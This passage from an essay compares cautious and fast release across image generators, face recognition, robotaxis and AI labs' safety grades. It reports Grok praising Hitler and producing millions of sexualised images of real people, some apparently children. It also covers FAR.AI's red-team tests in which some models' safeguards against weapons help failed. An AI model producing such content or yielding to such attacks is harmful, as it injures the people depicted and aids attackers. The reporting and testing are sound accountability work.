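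By then users had made more than 3 million pictures. Of those downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI's systems or its users had flagged fewer than 0.05%, and human reviewers upheld about 30% of the flags. Reviewers therefore upheld flags on fewer than one in 6,700 of these pictures. OpenAI had hand-picked the users, and they knew it was watching, so the figure is a poor guide to how the public would behave. Still, OpenAI could track this rate as it let more people in, because every picture came from its own servers.

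At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have needed 19 years to admit a million. Nine weeks later, it announced that it would invite a million people "over the coming weeks" and began selling extra images (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Midjourney, a small independent laboratory, had opened its image generator to the public eight days before that announcement.

OpenAI foresaw that even a restricted preview of DALL·E 2 might encourage competitors. In a document on the model's risks, quoted in an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, it warned that demonstrating the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". OpenAI later called this worry acceleration risk in its report on GPT-4.

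### Stable Diffusion's two-week staged release

Stability AI also released its model, Stable Diffusion, to researchers first. Just over a thousand got access in the second week of August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), which noted that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL·E 2 from depicting public figures. On 22 August Stability published the weights for everyone, a step that had taken OpenAI nine months with GPT-2. Stability's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits researchers at the company Runway and at a Munich university, who were building on their own earlier work, so the model was not simply a response to DALL·E 2.

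Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, pointed out that anyone with a good enough graphics card could now run the model at home. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards, a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use and a classifier, on by default, that removed unwanted pictures. The company added that users could readily adjust the classifier. Because it ran on their own computers, they could also switch it off without Stability knowing.

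OpenAI dropped its waiting list for DALL·E on 28 September, 37 days after Stability's public release. It said in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that it had learned from real use and made its filters better at rejecting sexual and violent requests. By then DALL·E had more than 1.5 million active users, who made over 2 million pictures a day. In early November, OpenAI let developers build DALL·E into their own products. *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported that 3 million people were using DALL·E by then and making 4 million pictures a day.

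Stable Diffusion may well have hastened the end of OpenAI's waiting list, but OpenAI's big expansion of access came in July, a month before Stability published anything. OpenAI already had reasons to grow, including a paid product and a rival in Midjourney. Better filters may also have been a real reason, though OpenAI did not publish a new violation rate to compare with the one from May.

Google was far slower. It offered a few very limited Imagen demos in its AI Test Kitchen app and began letting people generate pictures in an experimental version of Search in October 2023, 17 months after the paper. Its caution did not prevent embarrassment when its image generation reached a wide audience. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, after it had drawn racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google had overcorrected for the bias towards lighter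 skin that its researchers had worried about.

Large firms' caution about image generation therefore mostly let less cautious rivals release first, and it delayed public access only briefly. OpenAI had a generator good enough to show people in April 2022, and the public could run a comparable one in August. Testing would have taken some of those months anyway. Google withheld its generator for much longer, but this had little effect on public access because other companies' generators were available throughout.

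### Weights that nobody can recall

The companies that waited also lost any say in how the technology reached the public. OpenAI could keep improving DALL·E 2's filters, but people could now use Stable Diffusion to make the pictures those filters blocked.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of LAION-5B, the much larger successor to the collection that had worried Google. It consists of nearly 6 billion captioned web links to images, and Stable Diffusion's developers had drawn their training pictures from it. Thiel used LAION's own safety scores to pick out suspicious links, compared the pictures with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, and asked child protection organisations to check the results. He found 3,226 entries suspected of being child abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

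That is a tiny share of the collection, and Thiel was cautious in his claims about its effect on the models. A model that has learned what children and sex look like can combine the two even if its training data contained no abuse. But the study confirmed Google's warning about the data. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in 2024.

Offenders had started using image generators well before then. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material from the internet, found 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. In 2025 it found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024. These counts cover every kind of generator and depend partly on how hard the charity looks, so they can't show how much of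 the abuse is due to Stability's decision.

A 2025 study from the Oxford Internet Institute gives better evidence about open weights. Its researchers counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models that people had adapted to depict identifiable individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many were intended for making sexual images. People can only adapt a model like this if they have its weights. However, not all sexual imagery depends on open weights. Grok, the chatbot involved in a scandal over sexualised pictures in early 2026, ran on xAI's own servers.

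A developer also cannot repair copies of a model that other people already have. Stability filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, but many users disliked the new model and kept the old one. In August 2024 Runway removed the popular version 1.5 from the website where it had published the weights, but other people soon uploaded copies.

Defenders of open release still have a serious case. Stability spoke of "empowering billions of people" to make art, and hobbyists and small companies built many tools on Stable Diffusion that no single company would have built. Open release also lets outsiders look for faults that a closed developer could keep to itself. Thiel could examine LAION's data because LAION had published it. And if only a few large companies control image generators, those companies decide what images everyone else may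 generate.

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should measure the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models and older software. This is the right standard, and it supports the defence of open weights in some areas, such as propaganda, where people could fake pictures long before 2022. The defence is much weaker for sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software could produce those too, but it took skill and time, whereas the Oxford study found that someone with about 20 pictures of a person could adapt a model on a home computer in 15 minutes.

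Stability could have kept most of the artistic benefits by running the model on its own servers for a few months while it studied misuse. But it would have given up the open release that set it apart from OpenAI and Midjourney. In October 2022, less than two months after that release, it announced $101 million in funding.

### How the large companies gave up face recognition

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built a tool for recognising faces and withheld it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology that Google had built and then decided to stop. He feared that people could use it "in a very bad way", and he predicted that some other company would release such a tool.

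Facebook got at least as far in developing face recognition. Around the start of 2017, according to a later New York Times report, a Facebook engineer showed colleagues a smartphone strapped to a hat that spoke the names of people in front of its camera. Facebook never released the device, but for about a decade it offered software that recognised users' friends in uploaded photographs and suggested their names.

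Amazon and other companies were meanwhile selling face recognition to the police, and researchers had begun to show that some of the technology worked badly for some groups. In a 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who later left Google in the dispute over language models, tested commercial software that classifies people as male or female from a photograph. It was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

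Three companies withdrew within four days of one another in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd:

| Company | Date | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 8 June | General-purpose face recognition products |
| Amazon | 10 June | Police use of its software for one year, later extended indefinitely |
| Microsoft | 11 June | Sales to US police until there is a national law |

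The timing points strongly to reputation, because being seen to help the police had become more damaging to a company's name that week, while the software had not become less accurate. IBM also had little business to lose. In 2023 it took a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics system for the British government that would include face matching.

Facebook followed in November 2021, when it shut down its system and deleted more than a billion faceprints, the measurements it used to recognise people. Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses* attributes the decision to growing criticism from privacy advocates and regulators. Money must have mattered too, since earlier that year a judge had approved Facebook's $650 million settlement with users in Illinois, whose law lets people sue companies that collect their faceprints without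 consent.

### What Clearview AI and PimEyes sold meanwhile

Schmidt's prediction came true in 2017, when Clearview AI started in New York and PimEyes, a face search engine, appeared in Poland. Both collect photographs from the open web, turn each face into a set of numbers and look for the closest matches to a new picture. Clearview sells mostly to the police. Anyone can use PimEyes, which tells people to search only for themselves but has no reliable way to check that they do.

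The Times revealed Clearview's work in January 2020. The company said then that it had more than 3 billion images and that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used it. PimEyes' owner told the paper in 2023 that his database held nearly 3 billion faces and that people ran about 118,000 searches a day. The title of Vlačihová's Czech article on the two companies, *60 miliard tváří*, means "60 billion faces".

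Police forces kept using Clearview after the large companies withdrew. Nashville's airport police started using it in May 2020, a month before IBM's announcement, and were still customers in September 2026, according to Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*. Techdirt, a site very critical of Clearview, lists US immigration enforcement among the company's high-spending customers.

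Supporters point to cases that the police would otherwise have struggled to solve. Indiana's state police told the Times that they had identified a gunman within 20 minutes of trying the app. Ukraine has used it to identify dead soldiers. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six accounts for missing-person investigations. But these are single cases, mostly told by people who use or sell the product, and they don't show how often a search leads to the wrong person. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Quran Reid for nearly a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after a detective there relied on a Clearview match.

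Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, Britain fined it £7.5 million the same year, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview says that European privacy law doesn't apply to it. In October 2026 it was still contesting the British fine, arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Vlačihová calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing privacy rights and thinks the test is going badly so far.

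American lawsuits have changed more. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies. A judge approved a second settlement in March 2025. Because Clearview did not have the cash to pay the people whose faces it had collected, the settlement gives them a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. They now profit if Clearview grows, and it is trying to. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that would automatically research a person's background and associates after matching their face.

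### Why the restraint lasted longer

Face recognition shows both displacement and delay, for different groups of people. Displacement happened with the police, who got a powerful search engine for strangers' faces from Clearview instead of from Google or Amazon. Members of the public who know about PimEyes can also pay for such a search engine, which arrived about six years after Google could perhaps have offered one. Six years is a generous estimate of the delay caused by Google's caution, since the software of 2011 was much less accurate and might have failed as a product. For everyone else, the delay has lasted about 15 years. No phone or pair of glasses from a large company identifies passing strangers for its owner, and the average person in a bar or at a protest is safer as a result.

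One reason is that the large companies lost little by staying out of face recognition. The 2025 settlement implies that Clearview was worth about $225 million, less than Alphabet earned in revenue every eight hours in 2022. Neither Clearview nor PimEyes threatened to draw users away from Search or Facebook. In the worked example of a large firm and a startup, the large firm launches when it begins to lose customers by waiting, which never happened with face recognition. In image generation, by contrast, OpenAI was competing with Midjourney and then Stability for the same users within months.

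The law also discouraged large companies from releasing face recognition. Illinois sets damages for each person affected, so a company with more users faces a larger bill. Facebook paid $650 million there, and in 2024 its parent company, Meta, agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion. Clearview settled by handing over shares. The threat of a lawsuit restrains a rich company more than a poor one, which helps explain why large companies remained cautious and a startup did not. No comparable law covered image generators in 2022.

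Clearview did not publish its database or software. If it had, as Stability did with its weights, no settlement could have cut off private companies' access to the search engine.

### Face recognition returns to consumer products

The restraint is now weakening. In late 2024 Meta began using face recognition again, to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' pictures. In December 2025 Amazon gave its Ring doorbells a feature that recognises familiar visitors, but did not offer it in Illinois or Texas. Both uses are much narrower than identifying strangers.

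Meta is planning a more ambitious feature for its smart glasses, known inside the company as "Name Tag". It would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report from February. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly wants the feature to set the glasses apart from rival products, a use Meta didn't have for the technology before it sold glasses.

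One internal memo discussed launching in a "dynamic political environment", when privacy groups would be busy elsewhere. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* adds that Meta considered releasing the feature first at a conference for the blind. The proposed timing is a clear case of caution about reputation without much concern for harm, since a stalker can misuse the glasses just as easily when campaigners are distracted. The privacy group EPIC (2026) responded by asking federal and state regulators to keep the feature off the market.

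On 4 June 2026 WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that an app downloaded to more than 50 million phones already contained much of the system, switched off. Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, said that "the feature does not exist", and its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting "absolutely dishonest". WIRED found that Meta removed nearly all the code the next day. Stone later described the feature as exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Bad publicity can evidently still make a large company pull back within a day, at least from something it hasn't launched.

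In July Bosworth confirmed that Meta was still considering face identification, and he made a good argument for it. He said that blind people most often ask to know who is in the room with them, and that veterans with brain injuries want help remembering whom they are talking to. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, quotes him as saying that these users want to recognise people they know and are "not asking for a global central database of faces". Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, reports that a Meta patent published in August describes glasses that would identify people and edit a highlight reel of the wearer's evening.

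Glasses that recognised only the wearer's friends would be far less dangerous than a version of Clearview available to everyone, but it is unclear whether Meta would stop there. For a test version of its app, Meta licensed software from Rank One, which supplies the police and the US military. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reports that the licence covers up to 10 million faces. That is far more people than any wearer knows, though the limit may only reflect how Rank One sells its software.

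## Robotaxis: a market in which the cautious company came out ahead

Waymo now runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, carrying passengers without a human driver, although Uber, General Motors and Tesla all tried to move faster. Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009 and turned the project into Waymo, a separate company, in 2016. Uber and General Motors have given up their own programmes. Companies had seemed to have much more to lose by waiting in this market than in face recognition, where large companies lost little by staying out.

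Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and one more year to drive the next 10 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company argued that it should compare its cars with a safe driver, and that beating people driving at their worst was not enough. It opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. In May 2023 it still provided only 10,000 rides a week, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

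Waymo launched before its rivals, starting in a small area and expanding gradually, whereas Google let OpenAI release a chatbot to the public first. Waymo's success is therefore better evidence for staged release than for holding a product back.

### The fatal Uber crash

Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015, and within three years the unit employed more than 1,000 people. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the crash and described it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

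The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, Uber's design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the human operator to react. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in warning and braking systems.

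The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for failing to assess risks and supervise its operators, which they attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The unit had no safety division and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing on public roads. It seldom checked the videos of its operators, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

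In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the second operator's work simple enough for the driver to do. But a second operator might have noticed that the driver was not watching the road.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. It sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year by then, so the crash was probably not the only reason for the sale.

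### What Cruise left out of its crash report

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016, and by 2023 Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco and expanding to other cities. On 2 October that year, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, Smart Cities Dive reported. According to Cruise, the car misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward. It dragged her about 20 feet, and she suffered serious injuries.

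Cruise's first explanations focused on the fact that another driver had started the accident. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) recounts that Cruise did not acknowledge to the public or regulators that its car had dragged the woman. California's motor vehicle department learned about the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned.

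Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that nobody had intentionally misled regulators. It blamed technical difficulties, bad judgment, poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that General Motors was also the firm's client. Quinn Emanuel's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about those at General Motors.

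Later in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving federal regulators a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence their investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That charge is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding about intent. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that a California regulator fined Cruise a further $112,500.

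These penalties were trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent nearly $10 billion, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. Losing the permit did far more damage, because Cruise could not run its driverless service in San Francisco while Waymo continued to expand. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business when it ended its funding for Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. It did not mention the collision, but Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* described the market as "costly and full of reputational pitfalls".

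Other evidence suggested that Cruise had expanded too early. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crashes per mile in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. The comparison covers only about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise.

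### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about three instead of 58. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

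The comparison group comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. They also raise the injury-crash figure for human drivers, since federal researchers estimate that 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries does not include the adjustment.

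Most of this research comes from Waymo's own staff, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. But Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can check the calculation. Federal rules require it to report every crash in which anyone allegedly suffered an injury.

The average driver is a fairly low standard, because it includes drunk or tired people and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, set a higher standard by comparing Waymo with drivers of the newest cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

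Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objections that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads it has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Their rarity matters most for deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so at the national rate there would be only about three deaths over the whole distance Waymo has driven. That is too few to show how much safer its cars are in the worst crashes. Waymo also acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day, and that its results come from cities with little snow. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

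*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial outside check on these comparisons. It examines the mix of crash types across driverless operators, which requires no mileage figures but cannot show how often the cars crash. The results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

None of these objections comes close to accounting for a 95% reduction in serious crashes. Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers on the city streets they use. The evidence is much weaker for freeways, and little of it applies to other companies' cars.

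### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo still opens new markets in stages. In San Diego and Tampa, it first admitted people who had signed up, a few at a time, and according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), it opened the service to everyone about six weeks later. In late October, it announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles across five areas (*Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

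Waymo's growth has been uneven. The company halted freeway trips for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides fell over the summer. Rides recovered to about 357,000 a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Tesla took much longer than it had promised. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla gave its first robotaxi rides in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and human supervisors. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the supervisors appeared to have left the Austin fleet only in August 2026.

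Since then Tesla has grown very quickly. Its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles in total by late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In the week ending 18 October they drove 438,000 in Austin alone. Musk said competition with Waymo there "was never a real contest", but *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that he was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average of 406,000 miles. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, about seven times what Tesla drove in its best week.

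On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted that the total may include supervised driving. Even if all those miles were unsupervised, average drivers would have had only about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, at the rate Waymo uses for comparison, so it is too early to judge from such crashes whether Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's. Waymo is clearly ahead for now, but if Tesla keeps growing at this pace, the lead could disappear within a few years.

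### Why Uber and Cruise lost ground

A robotaxi crash happens in public, and the car records it. Investigators could reconstruct the last 5.6 seconds before the Uber crash and identify the company responsible. Arizona acted against Uber eight days after that crash, and California suspended Cruise 22 days after one of its cars was in a crash. Sewell Setzer's conversations with Character.AI were private, and the company took more than a year and a half after his death to bar children from open-ended chats.

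A state can also stop a robotaxi company from operating, whereas no chatbot developer needed a permit to launch. The threat of suspension gave Uber and Cruise a strong reason to avoid serious crashes, but it did not prevent them. States also step in late. Arizona, for example, suspended Uber only after someone had died in a crash, and federal investigators listed the state's weak oversight among the contributing factors. California could not respond to the dragging until another agency told it what Cruise had left out.

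Companies can also choose where to operate. Kothari reports that most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in most other states. A careless company could still start there, although a bad crash would attract as much attention there as anywhere else.

The difficulty of entering the market also protected Waymo. OpenAI could rush out ChatGPT in thirteen days, but a robotaxi company needs years of road testing, a fleet of cars, and people to help when the software gets stuck. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars almost 162,000 times, or about four times per 100 rides. When Cruise stopped, no startup could replace it within weeks by downloading another company's model.

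Waymo could be patient because its parent, Alphabet, earned so much from search. Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that Alphabet had increased its investment two to three years earlier, when others were pessimistic and some were backing off. A careful startup without such a parent might have run out of money. Waymo's six-year head start on Uber's unit also explains part of its success.

Uber already dominated ride-hailing, General Motors was an old carmaker with a name to protect, and Alphabet had no taxi business, so the contest was not between a cautious incumbent and reckless newcomers. According to the law firm's report, Cruise largely operated independently of its owner, General Motors, which may be why General Motors' reputation did not make Cruise careful.

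### Did Waymo's slow expansion cost lives?

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, each year of delay means more people get hurt. Waymo estimated in 2026 that its cars, driving more than 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, reaching the same scale a year earlier would have prevented about 46 more. The number would be far larger if an earlier start also led robotaxis to replace a large share of ordinary driving sooner.

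In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled what would happen if self-driving cars went on sale when they were only 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of their scenarios the earlier release saved more lives, partly because the cars improved with experience.

Their argument applies only once the cars are safer than human drivers, and Waymo's present record does not show that its software was that safe in 2018. Uber's and Cruise's records show the danger of putting more cars on the road before a company can manage the risk. A bad crash could also delay the benefits, as one did when Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

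Waymo's estimate also assumes that each of its miles replaces one that a person would have driven. In California, 47.9% of its miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider. If that share held everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles it drove with a rider. That is still about a third of the human rate per mile, so empty driving reduces the benefit but doesn't eliminate it.

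Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that he would have been glad to invest more in Waymo earlier, but that "we weren't at the level of maturity needed". The interview's summary puts this more strongly, saying he wishes he had funded Waymo even faster. Pichai added that Waymo had put safety first, so spending more then was not the right thing to do. If he is right, extra money would have put few safe cars on the road any sooner. He has an interest in defending his past budgets, but General Motors' experience with Cruise suggests that money alone was not enough.

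## xAI, DeepSeek and whether later entrants do less safety work

Character.AI and Clearview were less careful than the large companies that had held back, but a unit of Uber and a subsidiary of General Motors had the worst robotaxi records. Language models allow a broader test, because outside experts have graded most of the leading developers on the same criteria. The most useful cases are xAI and DeepSeek, which both started in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

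### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then graded the companies from F to A+ in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged each company's grades within each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

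| Company | Founded | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1998 (Google) | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 2004 | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1999 (Alibaba) | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | 2023 | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 2023 | not graded | F | 0.33 |

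Size explains very little of this. The three companies in large, older technology groups (Google, Meta and Alibaba) average 1.40. The six founded to build AI average 1.21 and include both the best and the worst.

Age looks like a better predictor, though the pattern is recent. The three companies founded in 2023 received the three failing grades, averaging 0.48 against 1.67 for the other six. In December 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth, although *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed both among the companies with very poor marks. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. xAI, then a year old, did better than Meta. Its grade has since fallen, but if youth were the problem, the grade should have risen as xAI hired people and wrote procedures.

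The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The institute could not verify their claims, and only five of the nine answered its survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI did not. A company that tested its models thoroughly but told nobody would get a poor grade. The experts also weighed the indicators within each area as they saw fit, so two of them could grade the same evidence differently for reasons that the average doesn't show.

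Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute itself, by answering its survey and by endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. Two indicators are too few to account for the gap between a C+ and an F. The institute also doesn't seem to have favoured xAI, even though the company's founder, Elon Musk, gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

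Only the "current harms" area concentrates on how products behave in use, and the companies rank differently in it. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, ahead of Meta's D-, while xAI failed. Even these grades rest largely on benchmark tests, and the institute conceded that they probably understate the harm people suffer.

The research organisation FAR.AI avoided the problem of disclosure by testing models directly. Its researchers tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and estimated what it would cost an attacker to succeed reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those of xAI's Grok 4.5 failed, as one would expect from the index, but so did those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google has far more money and staff than Anthropic or OpenAI.

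More such ratings are coming. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests, so a developer can't score well by making a model refuse everything.

### xAI before the image scandal

Musk helped found OpenAI and later left it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The same year, he started xAI to compete with companies that had a several-year head start. He wanted its chatbot, Grok, to be "maximally truth-seeking" and edgier than its rivals.

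The kind of scandal that Google had feared for years did xAI very little harm. On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". Microsoft's Tay had failed in much the same way. xAI deleted posts and apologised, and it launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the incident. Less than a week later the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

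xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for this, though employees of rival laboratories seldom criticise one another's launches by name. On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a short report, along with the final version of its safety framework, which it had promised for May.

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons, and a few senior managers covered other risks. Three of those managers announced in early December that they were leaving. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s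 Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users at the end of 2025, or about 28 million for each member of a three-person team.

xAI was not short of money. On 6 January 2026 it announced that investors had put in $20 billion, so the size of the safety team reflected its priorities and not its means.

### Sexualised images on X

According to former employees who spoke to the Post, Musk spent much of 2025 pressing xAI to make Grok more popular, and promoted a measure called "user active seconds". The company loosened its limits on sexual material and released the companion chatbot Ani. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The safety staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

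In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person. Many users asked it to undress women. X's filters were a poor defence because they caught child abuse material mainly by comparing it with a database of known images, which doesn't contain newly generated ones.

The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Computer Weekly reported that another group, AI Forensics, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images in a sample of posts from the last week of December. Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok. The Centre's estimate includes sexualised pictures of people wearing some clothes, so his statement doesn't contradict it. Common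 Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, rated Grok's risk "unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

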